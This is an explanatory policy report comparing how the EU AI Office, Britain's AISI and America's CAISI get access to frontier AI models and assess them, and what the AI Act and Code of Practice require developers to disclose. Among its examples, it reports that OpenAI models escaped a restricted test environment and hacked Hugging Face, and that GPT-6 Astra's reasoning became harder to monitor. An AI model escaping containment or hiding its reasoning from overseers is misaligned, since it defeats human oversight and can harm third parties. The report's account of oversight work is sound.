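# The EU AI Office and US–UK cooperation in assessing frontier AI models

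## Who assesses frontier models in Brussels, London and Washington

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. Private companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and since 2023 several governments have set up their own bodies to examine them. A model that can find flaws in software or guide an amateur through a dangerous laboratory procedure matters to national security, and a government that relies on the developer's word cannot check what the model can do. The bodies responsible are the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in Brussels; the AI Security Institute (AISI) in London; and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in Washington.

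In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security vulnerabilities that the company kept it from general release. It gave the model to 12 large technology companies and about 40 other organisations. AISI also tested it and published an assessment within about a week of the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, which draws on reporting by POLITICO. Of eight European national cybersecurity agencies that POLITICO approached, only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. Those talks had given the BSI some insight into how the model worked, but it had not been able to test it. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the EU Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with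 EU law. POLITICO could not find out whether those contacts covered Mythos or whether the Office had access to it.

From their legal powers, one would expect the reverse. AISI has no legal right to see any model, while the AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and has been able to demand information and access since August 2026. Those powers had not yet taken effect in April, which explains part of the gap. It is harder to say how much of the rest is due to staff, law or security ties. That depends on what the three bodies are and what they do when they assess a model.

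### What an assessment contains

An assessment is a body's documented judgement of a model's capabilities, safeguards and risks. To judge capabilities, testers set the model tasks such as breaking into a practice network, or they measure uplift, the difference between how well people do a task with and without the model's help. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, is taking comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift until February 22, 2027. To judge safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse, testers mostly try to get round them. They also review the developer's own evidence, which covers its internal test results, its security arrangements and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Security Institute also researches whether models behave as intended, whether people can keep control of those that do not, and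 whether a model could copy itself or carry out AI research alone.

What a tester can learn depends heavily on the terms of access, including timing. A tester who gets a model some weeks before release can report a weakness while the developer still has time to fix it or hold the model back. The same finding after release helps governments and companies prepare their defences, but users already have the model by then, and nobody can recall it if its parameters are free to download.

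The version tested also matters, because developers keep changing a model up to its release and often afterwards. A result from an early version may not hold for later ones, since further training may make the model more capable and the safeguards for public release may not have been in place during the test. A model in a chat window is also not equivalent to the same model with tools, a long time limit and permission to run code.

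If a model refuses a tester's request for help with a chemical weapon, the refusal shows that the safeguard held against that request. It doesn't show whether the model knows the answer and could provide it to someone who got round the safeguard or stole the model. A full assessment therefore needs both the version that customers will use, to test the safeguards, and a version with the refusals weakened or removed, to measure the underlying capability. An ordinary subscription supplies only the customers' version. CAISI often gets models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, a summary of the centre's 2026 agreements with those three companies.

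Even with good access, AISI could not say with certainty whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems, though it judged the model a significant leap over earlier frontier models in cyber capability, according to The Decoder.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, raise few of these problems. CAISI has assessed two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and any government with enough computing power and skilled staff could do the same. But a body that assessed only open-weight models would be studying cyber capabilities months after closed frontier models had reached them. When the AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks, recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

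### The AI Office, AISI and CAISI

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, a few months before the AI Act entered into force, according to the OECD's policy database. The Office sits in the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). Supervising models is only part of its job. The Commission lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and innovation policy. The two relevant here are the regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit. They focus mainly on systemic-risk models, the general-purpose models under the Act's strictest duties. The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* covers the enforcement powers, which are in Articles 91 to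 93.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. She said over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The regulation and safety units together employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Pour Demain, a think tank, considers the projected staffing and budget inadequate and wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Lawfare reports. Recruitment has been slow in the past. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described a period when the Office had neither a head of its safety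 unit nor a lead scientific adviser, though it had by then hired researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It has more than 100 technical staff, probably over twice as many as the AI Office's safety unit, and can pay above standard government rates. AISI states that its budget is £66 million a year, and it has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) on how AISI and the AI Office might work together, reports that by March 2025 AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had evaluated none.

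AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged with the business department in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026). AISI presumably moved to the merged department, but the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI's two directors published at the end of November, still carried the old department's name.

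The merger did not give AISI any power over developers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the merged department, wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, and the government cannot make a company act when AISI's findings differ from the company's own. In a recent example, AISI lost its early access for 17 days in the autumn after the White House reportedly asked American developers to hold new models back from it. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) interpret this as a sign that the institute can no longer take such access for granted.

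CAISI is less settled than either. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", but its testing agreements predate the change and the older name is still more familiar. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By the time of its 2026 agreements it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI is also meant to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation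 of American technologies" by foreign governments. This makes it an awkward partner for the AI Office, whose job is to regulate models, many of them American.

CAISI does all this on very little money. Congress allocated it $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House of Representatives asked for full funding for NIST. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operational budget at $15 million, which is still a fraction of AISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, calls the centre "tiny" and describes a year of upheaval. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two unnamed former officials said that the centre's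 staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The same story reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Senator Budd had already asked the White House in June about reports of an order to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Some publishing has continued, as NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out that same month, and still issues guidance on methods. CAISI's legal footing was also weak. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law, which indicates that it had until then rested largely on executive decisions.

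| | AI Office | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | European Commission (DG CONNECT) | UK science and technology department, merged with the business department in July 2026 | NIST, in the US Department of Commerce |
| Mandate | Supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act | Test models and research their risks for government | Test models for national security risks; support voluntary standards |
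| Legal power over developers | Can require information and, where necessary, access to models, since August 2026 | None | None; works by voluntary agreement |
| Staff | More than 140 in all; 71 in the regulation and safety units | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", with an acting director (ABC News) |
| Budget | Part of the Commission's budget | £66 million a year; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year; $15 million according to IFP |

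ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is separate from the AI Office, though press coverage of Mythos often mentioned the two together. It is based in Athens, has its own legal mandate, and helps EU institutions and member states protect their networks and respond to attacks. It does not supervise AI developers under the AI Act. In April ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. Pisonero Hernández reports that the company later offered it access to Mythos. ENISA also supports DG CONNECT, the AI Office's parent department, so what it learned could reach the department. But Anthropic made the offer at its own discretion, and using a model to look for holes in European networks is a different job from deciding whether its developer has met its obligations. Some member states also have their own bodies, such as France's INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation founded in 2025.

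### Access, documents, exchange and recognition

Governments usually know some things about a model and not others, although news reports tend to treat them as either informed or uninformed. A body with access can examine the model itself, as AISI did with Mythos Preview, while a body that receives documents judges the developer's description of it. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office a Model Report, in which they explain a model's systemic risks and why they judge them acceptable. The report can include things that an outside tester would struggle to discover, such as how the developer protects the model from theft. But someone who has only the report cannot rerun the developer's tests or try one the developer left out.

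Government bodies that assess AI models share findings with their counterparts abroad. Sharing findings with allies is one of the AI Security Institute's aims. It has had a formal partnership with CAISI since 2024, and the two have carried out a joint exercise. Much of the exchange between governments concerns methods and reveals little sensitive information. The international network of AI safety institutes, in which the AI Office represents the Commission, has published practices for evaluating models. Sharing results about a named, unreleased model is more delicate, because they may expose both a company's trade secrets and a workable method of attack.

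Recognition goes further than exchanging results, because one authority gives another's assessment legal or practical effect instead of repeating it. For example, AISI might test a model's cyber capabilities and send its report to the AI Office. If the Office weighs the report with its other evidence, the two have exchanged results. If the Office accepts the test as settling a question under the AI Act, so that the developer need not answer it again, it has recognised AISI's assessment and would be answerable for a judgement that AISI made.

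Thurnherr and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their brief. They sort possible joint work by how closely the two bodies would have to engage, from separation through communication and coordination to collaboration. They class sharing interpretations of test results as communication, which carries no expectation that the other side will act differently, and mutual recognition of results as collaboration. They place evaluations that need sensitive information or deep access to a model under separation, so each body would run the most sensitive tests alone. The brief is a non-binding proposal, made before the AI Office had a working technical unit.

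### Classified information and the Five Eyes

Some test results are too sensitive to share through ordinary channels. Governments classify information whose disclosure could damage national security, and people can see it only if they hold a clearance, which follows a background check, and need that particular material for their work. The closest arrangement among allies for sharing it is the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. No EU member state belongs, and by custom members do not pass on what they receive without the consent of the country it came from. The partnership centres on signals intelligence agencies, such as America's NSA and Britain's GCHQ. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director earlier in 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer.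 CAISI coordinates with the US intelligence community, and although its own mandate is for unclassified evaluations, its 2026 agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments. AISI and CAISI are not intelligence agencies, and Five Eyes membership does not give them a right to test models, but it does give London and Washington long-established channels for discussing a sensitive result once one of them has it.

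## Four views of how the EU should get its evidence on frontier models

The AI Office is not part of the Five Eyes, so it has to get its evidence on frontier models some other way. Some officials and researchers would leave the most dangerous testing to security agencies, beginning in the developer's home country. Others would rely on legal powers, on technical cooperation between testing bodies, or on a European team that can do the testing itself. Some people hold two of these views at once. Ursula von der Leyen, for example, heads the Commission, which enforces the AI Act, but in September 2026 she also called for international collaboration on testing and said she would invite the main frontier laboratories for talks, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

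### Security agencies first, beginning in the home country

American officials put this case most bluntly in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. An unnamed senior administration official told POLITICO that the White House did so "because they're American companies" and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports these remarks and notes that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had made the request.

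The argument is strongest for cyber capabilities. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software will find some that American hospitals, banks and ministries have not yet fixed. Each additional body that holds the model or the results is another place from which someone could steal them. Thurnherr and colleagues, who favour cooperation in most areas, also warn that sharing sensitive pre-release findings more widely than necessary increases the "attack surface". The home government can also act quickly on a bad result because it has jurisdiction over the company.

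A milder version of the argument would admit foreign testers with a good record. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who suggested in May that Anthropic might have wanted "only the highest quality external testers" for Mythos, with as little leaking and bureaucracy as possible. He said AISI had "a proven track record", while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". Law was explaining what the company might have been thinking and did not recommend the arrangement. Under his explanation, the Office could still gain access by building up a record. It cannot become American, however, so the White House official's reason leaves it much less room.

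Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a London think tank, expects Washington to go further in this direction, though he doesn't necessarily want it to. After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, he called the news "just the start of what is to come". Any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", he wrote, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. It could then see foreign institutes that depend on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If he is right about AISI, which is not a regulator, the AI Office's prospects are probably worse, because its stated job is to govern that technology.

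Evidence that the home government is not the best tester would count against leaving the testing to it. German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that the US AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. But Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, and in November CAISI had no head, according to Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026). If AISI regularly finds weaknesses that American testers miss, making it wait until they have finished gives the developer less time to fix those weaknesses. CAISI is also supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules, so a European regulator would be unwise to assume that a model is safe because CAISI has reported no problems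 with it.

Delay also puts everyone without early access at a disadvantage. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, argues that a company's restraint works only until open-weight developers catch up. Until then, only defenders who have seen what is coming can prepare. The "six months" in the title is a rough figure, but it fits AISI's comparison of cyber skills. On that timetable, a European government that waits several months for the results would get them at about the time attackers get a comparable model.

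The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A reversal in under three weeks suggests that American security did not really require the request, unless US agencies had finished their reviews by then.

### Legal power instead of goodwill

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew the opposite lesson from the Mythos 5.1 episode. He wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. He was criticising AISI rather than praising the AI Office, but the AI Act comes much closer to what he asked for than the British arrangement does.

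The Commission can now demand documentation under Article 91 of the Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) dates these powers to August 2. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has called the Act a strong basis for dealing with the problems AI agents cause and promised to keep enforcing it despite American resistance to international regulation. She argues that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a POLITICO report.

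People who favour legal powers can point to how erratic voluntary cooperation has been. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, then a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Martino Lena accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith, but she objects that good faith and commercial incentives are "doing work regulators ought to be doing", and that the public may be lucky when the result favours safety. A legal duty still applies when a company changes its mind. It also covers developers who would never invite testers, including foreign ones, who must appoint a representative in the EU before they put a systemic-risk model on the European market.

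Access to a large market backs up the duty. In April 2026 the AI Office convened an expert forum on frontier AI, and more than 100 experts contributed to its findings. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) reports that they counted the EU's market size and regulatory strength among its main sources of leverage. The findings are not the Commission's official position, and the experts were discussing Europe's ability to use frontier models as well as to examine them. But the same reasoning applies to examination alone, because a developer that wants European customers has a reason to answer the regulator's questions, whatever its own government thinks of them.

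It is doubtful that this is enough, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The exemption made it unclear how the Act could be enforced in this case, according to a New York Times article that Uuk also summarises. AISI's best evidence comes from the period before release, so a regulator with strong powers over released models could still learn of a danger later than an institute with no powers but a good relationship with the developer.

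Documents also have limits, even when a developer provides everything the Code of Practice asks for. Martino Lena argues that the Code leaves developers to decide what is relevant and how to describe it, which can make value judgements look like technical method. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra counted the model's refusals as successes in tests for dangerous capabilities, on the assumption that the model could have done whatever it refused to do. That assumption is cautious and defensible, but the document doesn't identify it as a choice. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its good behaviour as a safeguard. Martino Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points in a model's development where such judgements arise, and to have developers state what they decided at each one.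 Without this list, she thinks, the Office will continue to judge companies by standards they wrote themselves.

CEPS points out that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model's weights. This is a strong argument against relying on law to control models. It matters less for gathering evidence, because the AI Office can download the weights too.

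The Commission's critics in Parliament mostly accept the law but object to how little the Commission has done with it. Axel Voss, a German member and an ally of von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. By October the rules faced their first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case for legal power would be much weaker if the Office, with its powers in force, still received models later than AISI or with less freedom to test them, or if developers kept their strongest models out of Europe to avoid giving the Office access. If the law forced a developer to hand over a model it had refused to show, that would be good evidence for legal power.

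### Technical cooperation, whatever the bodies' legal status

AISI and the AI Office need much of the same science. Both have to work out whether a model gives real help to someone planning an attack, and a badly designed test will mislead a regulator as easily as a research institute. Thurnherr and colleagues start from this overlap in their policy brief, published in March 2025 through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They attach conditions to each of their four levels of engagement.

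| Level | What the two bodies do | When it suits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Staff from both solve a problem together | Sensitivity is minimal, and the problem is urgent or too big for one body | Joint tests of released models; mutual recognition of results |
| Coordination | Each adapts its work to fit the other's | Security risks are low, and one body has skills the other needs | Agreeing who evaluates which models; common ways to measure performance |
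| Communication | Each informs the other, without expecting it to change course | Both gain from shared evidence, and sensitivity is minimal | Sharing incident reports and interpretations of tests |
| Separation | Each works alone | Information is sensitive, joint work costs too much, or priorities differ | Pre-release tests for national security threats |

Under one proposal, AISI could lead on new test methods, frontier capabilities and open-source testing software, while the AI Office could standardise evaluation, build it into regulation and support independent testers. The proposal highlights AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which could help both the Office and developers who need to show that they comply with the Act. The two bodies could begin with a memorandum of understanding and jointly fund researchers to spend time in both. Cavanaugh and Camilleri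 report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. If the AI Office and AISI both ran a test in Inspect on the same version of a model, each could check the other's result without a treaty.

The British government also favours cooperation, at least in general terms. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said of AI's risks, "No country can tackle them alone." Brundage called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent". His remark about AISI's capacity also supports cooperation, since if the most capable public tester is in London, other governments are worse off whenever a developer bypasses it. But the spokesperson was defending AISI's relations with companies, and neither he nor Brundage offered to share results with Brussels. Virkkunen came closer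 in the autumn, when she called for national AI safety bodies to work together more closely.

Under the conditions in the middle column, collaboration, coordination and communication all suit work of low sensitivity, but a finding that an unreleased model can break into hardened networks is about as sensitive as such work gets. Under the paper's rules, AISI and the AI Office would therefore cooperate least on the evidence the AI Office finds hardest to get. Mutual recognition falls under collaboration, which has the lowest tolerance for sensitive material. The paper does cite AISI's joint pre-release tests with the United States, Japan and Singapore as precedents for testing with the AI Office, once the Office has a technical unit. It also says the two could still work together on the less sensitive parts of a secret evaluation.

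The bodies' legal status may also matter more than advocates of cooperation would like. Companies share proprietary information with AISI because they trust it, and the AI Office can investigate those same companies. The brief lists this difference as a consideration, along with each body's relations with defence agencies, but does not work out its consequences. If AISI passed on a finding and the Office opened a case based on it, the developer might well hesitate to give AISI its next model, and AISI could not legally require it to. One such case would seriously weaken the argument for cooperation. So would years of exchange that never included results about a named model, because the Office would have good tests but nothing new to run them on.

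### Testing capacity and a presence of Europe's own

In May 2026, while the Commission was still trying to get access to Mythos, several members of the European Parliament concluded that Europe depended too much on others. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin told Schaefer that talk of European autonomy means little "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". Sandro Gozi, also a French member of the liberal Renew group, said that "Europe cannot depend on private companies or decisions taken outside Europe" to protect itself. Both were concerned first with protecting European networks from attacks that the model might assist. Access to the model would be enough for that purpose, and Yon-Courtin asked for it on equal terms.

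European research institutes have gone further and asked for staff who could use such access. CEPS wants an AI Office that can test models' offensive cyber skills itself and "isn't reliant on developer self-attestation", and it thinks the legal text is already mostly good enough. ENISA spent weeks petitioning an American company for a place in its access programme. CEPS argues that the EU is "queuing for" the industry rather than shaping it if it has to ask permission to see a threat to its own infrastructure. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay, because they need in-house expertise to carry out any of the paper's other proposals.

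Hungary has the most ambitious plan. In October it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. They would take part in a model's development and testing, assess its risks and, if necessary, intervene, even by slowing or stopping work on models they judged dangerous. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), Zoltán Tanács, the minister for science and technology, promoted the idea when EU telecommunications ministers met in Brussels on December 1. Tanács noted that Amodei had just proposed something similar in an essay, including a role for independent experts in development and testing. But he said that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments had to take up the matter. He also wanted the EU to initiate an international agreement, arguing that European countries would achieve more together than separately.

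FAST would address the main weakness of the present law by putting a team inside the laboratory, where it could see a model during the months that the AI Act leaves largely unregulated. The team could also watch how the developer ran its tests as well as read the results. But the obstacles are large. A power to halt development would probably need new legislation. Most of the laboratories are in the United States, and an administration that objected to British testers seeing models early is unlikely to welcome European officials with the power to stop them. Tanács's call for an international agreement makes more sense given these obstacles, though that would need American consent too.

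None of this requires Europe to build a frontier model. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which independent experts wrote between May and September, calls guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial. It discusses getting that access from foreign developers or from a European project, but concentrates on foreign developers because a successful European project would cost so much. The AI Office's expert forum also regarded weaker models as an imperfect substitute for frontier models. It recommended working with trusted partners that face similar constraints, which could describe Britain after September.

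Money and hiring are the practical test of whether Europe is serious about building capacity. Transformer attributed the AI Office's recruitment trouble to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities among member states, and only pay is a matter of budget. The argument for capacity will look much weaker if Europe builds a good team that still has nothing to test. That could happen, since Britain's AISI had the staff, computers and reputation, and lost its early access anyway. Martino Lena adds that extra experts would still be assessing models against standards the developers had set. Even if developers refuse access, though, a trained team can examine open-weight models at once and closed ones from the day of release, and can tell whether a developer's documents make sense.

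### Where the views part

The easiest disagreement to test is whether the law secures useful access, because the AI Office has had its powers since August. Access is useful if it comes early enough to affect a release and allows tests with the safeguards reduced. Newton-Rex's argument depends on legal compulsion securing roughly this kind of access. Hungary's proposal assumes that the Office's present powers are not enough to secure it.

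McBride and the British government disagree about how dependable allied access is. The government could point out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only days earlier, so one withheld model might be an exception. The Next Web proposed Anthropic's next launch as the test, but a single launch would show little, particularly after the White House had withdrawn its request. A better test would be whether AISI kept its access during a serious dispute between the British and US governments. The answer matters to the EU because it can make little use of AISI's results if AISI stops getting models.

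It is harder to say whether secrecy or politics keeps more evidence from the EU. Thurnherr and colleagues attribute the limits of cooperation mostly to confidentiality, which can be addressed with security clearances or summaries that leave out the method of attack. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, gave a purely political explanation for Britain's trouble. He wrote that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", by which he meant its regulation of online speech. If many people in Washington agree with him, better-protected documents will not help the EU, which also regulates American technology companies.

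The EU may not need recognition, since the AI Office could weigh AISI's reports with its other evidence. Recognition would mainly benefit developers, who could avoid answering the same question twice, and anyone who wants Europe to judge models for itself has reason to resist it. It would also save the Office staff time, which matters while it is still hiring.

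## What the AI Act obliges developers to show the AI Office

The usefulness of the AI Office's legal access depends on what the law entitles it to see and when. Article 2 of the AI Act covers every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, 2026). An American company that wants to sell a frontier model in Europe therefore has to follow the Act just as a French one does.

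The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed little for such a company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, banned systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and cut paperwork for smaller firms. It left the 2024 articles on model documentation and the Office's evaluations unchanged. It also added powers for the AI Office in new Articles 75a to 75d, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. These follow Article 75, which covers systems, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model.

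### Notification during training

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing Article 51's threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will, according to RGPD's *Article 52 Procedure*. Developers budget computing power well before a large training run, so they will often know by the time training starts. The Commission should then learn of the model months before customers do.

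The notification only has to show that the model meets the condition, which may take little more than an estimate of the computing power used to train it. It doesn't have to describe what the model can do, which nobody could know early in training. When notifying, the developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

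The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would come under these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the training-compute threshold within a few years, and they asked the Commission to raise it or to consider capabilities as well. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* now describes the threshold as under review. A higher threshold would let the Office concentrate on frontier models, but companies would not automatically have to notify it of capable models trained with less compute, so the Office would have to find those models itself.

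### Duties in the Act itself

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and test results. They have to give it to the AI Office only "upon request", according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. They must also inform companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, so a Chinese company that openly releases such a model must still meet them.

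The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page lists four further duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.

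Article 55 only contains duties for developers, and a company could fulfil all of them without any official examining its model. Some press reports attribute the power to inspect models to Article 55, but it comes from Article 92, in a different chapter of the Act. The Commission gained that power a year after the duties took effect.

Of the four duties, only incident reporting requires the company to send the Office anything without being asked. Under the Act alone, the Office would automatically receive only a notification during training and, after a serious incident, a report. Most of what it receives without asking comes from the Code of Practice.

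### The Framework and the Model Report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to systemic-risk models and sets out ten commitments. The first is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework. A company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the Office receives it no later than about a week before release.

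The Framework describes how the company manages risk in general and contains no test results for the new model. It defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and the protections the company needs at each tier. It has to cover at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

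The company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates, so the estimate may be vague, but it may still be the most useful part of the document for a regulator that cannot easily see unreleased models.

The Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. In it, the company justifies the release and names the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks and describes how the testers drew out the model's abilities. It also compares the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk at full capability.

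For each relevant test, the company also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the Office asks. A specialist can often tell from a few transcripts whether a low score on a hacking test means that the model lacks the skill, that it refused, or that the test software crashed.

Companies must state in the report which attackers they have protected the model against. Under the Code, these must include at least outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Companies have to plan for a foreign intelligence service, which could do much more, only if they expect one to attack. They must also outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months.

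Developers have to report changes that affect the general picture of risk. One of the Code's examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. OpenAI disclosed such a change in GPT-6 Astra and has signed the Code, so its Model Report on Astra should also cover the change. Martino Lena objects to how much discretion the Code leaves companies, but acknowledges that the safety chapter requires them to give reasons for some choices, such as their criteria for acceptable risk.

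The Code does not require a company to wait for the Office to approve, or even read, its Model Report before releasing a model. The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. In that case, the Office may first see the test results three weeks after customers get the model. This is probably the biggest practical difference from AISI's pre-release testing.

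After release, a company must update the report when something undermines the report's justification. If a deliberate change to the model requires a new report, the company must finish the new assessment and the report before releasing the change. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed, presents no more risk than an earlier safe model, or will have a more capable successor on the market within a month.

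Incident reports come faster. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights law | 15 days |

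The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would belong in the five-day row if the duty covers models that a company is still testing.

Other material stays with the company until the Office asks for it. This includes the detailed architecture of the model (the Model Report has only an outline), full descriptions of the evaluations and safeguards, and a record of the key decisions in the risk assessment. Companies must keep most of this for at least ten years after release. Officials have to know that something might matter before they can ask for it, which is harder for people who have never worked on the model.

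| What the AI Office receives | Automatically or on request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notification that a model meets the compute threshold | Automatically, within two weeks | Article 52 |
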